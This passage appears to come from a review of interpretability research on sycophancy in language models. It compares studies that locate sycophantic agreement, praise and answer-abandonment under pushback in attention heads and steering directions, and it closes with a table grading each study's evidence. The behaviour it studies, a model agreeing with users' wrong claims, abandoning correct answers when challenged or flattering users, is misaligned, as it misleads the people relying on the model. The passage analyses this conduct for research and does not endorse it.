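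Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu addressed this in a second experiment, on 64 questions, by using natural values. They replaced only the response direction's component of the state with its value under the non-sycophantic instruction, which removed 29.7% of the model's shift in preference towards sycophantic answers. Replacing everything except that component removed 48.5%, and replacing the complete state removed 80.8%. The response direction therefore contributes to the behaviour, but most of the difference between the instructions is in the rest of the state.

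They also compared the connections that carry the effect of steering with those that produce the instructed behaviour. About 3,000 connections between components were enough to pass on nearly the full effect of steering along the response direction. For the instructed behaviour, removing a set of about 9,800 connections eliminated most of the sycophancy, but keeping only those connections did not preserve it. Preserving most of it required keeping about 100,000. The counts come from differently defined networks, so their ratio means little, but an intervention can work through a small part of a model even if that part is not enough to produce the behaviour.

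### Several behaviours under one name

The studies may disagree about location partly because they measure different behaviours. When Chen and colleagues had the user reject a correct answer and propose another, eight of the ten most influential early heads were the same as when the user stated an opinion at the start. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", four of the ten were the same. Several of the heads specific to this pushback carried information about the model's original answer, apparently to suppress it.

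A set of neurons that changes how often a model abandons its answer when asked "Are you sure?" may therefore have little effect on whether it adopts an opinion the user states. The overlap between the two behaviors' mechanisms seems to depend on the model. Gupta and colleagues found that the attention heads responsible for the effect of their hints also accounted for 75% of abandoned answers after a challenge in Gemma-2-2B, but 44% in Llama-3.1-8B. Random heads accounted for at most 3%.

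Praise is even more distinct. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes sycophantic agreement from genuine agreement and from praise. If a model can produce the correct answer to 18 − 12 but agrees with a user who claims it is 5, the agreement is sycophantic, whereas agreeing that it is 6 is genuine. The model can also praise the user in either case, for example by calling them brilliant.

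Vennemeyer and colleagues found a separate direction for each behaviour and steered along each one. Averaged over layers, steering a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters towards sycophantic agreement changed the rate of that behaviour by 16.6 percentage points and the rate of the most affected other behaviour by 1.0. The effect was less specific in Llama-3.1-8B, where steering along the praise direction changed the rate of praise by 38.8 points and the rate of another behaviour by 7.9.

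The two kinds of agreement had almost identical directions in the early layers and separated only later. Intervening on early layers could therefore reduce sycophancy by making the model less willing to agree with anyone, including users who are right. Attention-based interventions can have the same problem. Gupta and colleagues cut Gemma-2-2B's attention to a user's suggestion to a tenth of its normal level, which removed 75% of the harm from wrong suggestions but also 76% of the benefit from correct ones.

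*Sycophantic Praise* (2026) reports that most excessive praise exaggerates the quality of the user's work. A model can do this without changing its position, so a pushback test would miss most of it. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) adds that two models with the same overall sycophancy score may fail for entirely different reasons. Averaging the tests would also have hidden the mixed results of retraining Gemma, which reduced mirroring but increased acceptance of delusions.

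### Placing the studies on the ladder

None of these studies scaled MLP neurons, so they neither confirm nor refute the pushback result for H-Neurons. For each study, the table gives the strongest claim it supports about the behaviour it measured, and the test that would add the most to that claim.

| Study | Behaviour | Claim supported | Missing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Choosing answers that match the user's views | Prediction; retraining also shifts the behaviour, but in both directions | Retrain random neurons on the same data |
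| Wang and colleagues | Adopting a stated opinion | Shift, for a whole layer | Make the same swap at other layers |
| Genadi and colleagues | Giving in to pushback | Specificity of the steering direction, in Llama only | Remove the heads, and compare with removing others |
| Chen and colleagues | Adopting a stated opinion | Shift, with partial evidence of necessity | Replace the outputs of random early heads |
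| Gupta and colleagues | Following hints in multiple-choice questions | Specificity, and necessity for most changed answers | Find the heads that matter for free-form answers |
| Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu | Following an instruction to be sycophantic | Shift, with a partial contribution at natural values | Repeat the replacement without such an instruction |
| Vennemeyer and colleagues | Agreement and praise | Shift, with largely separate effects on each behaviour | Remove each direction and count the behaviour |
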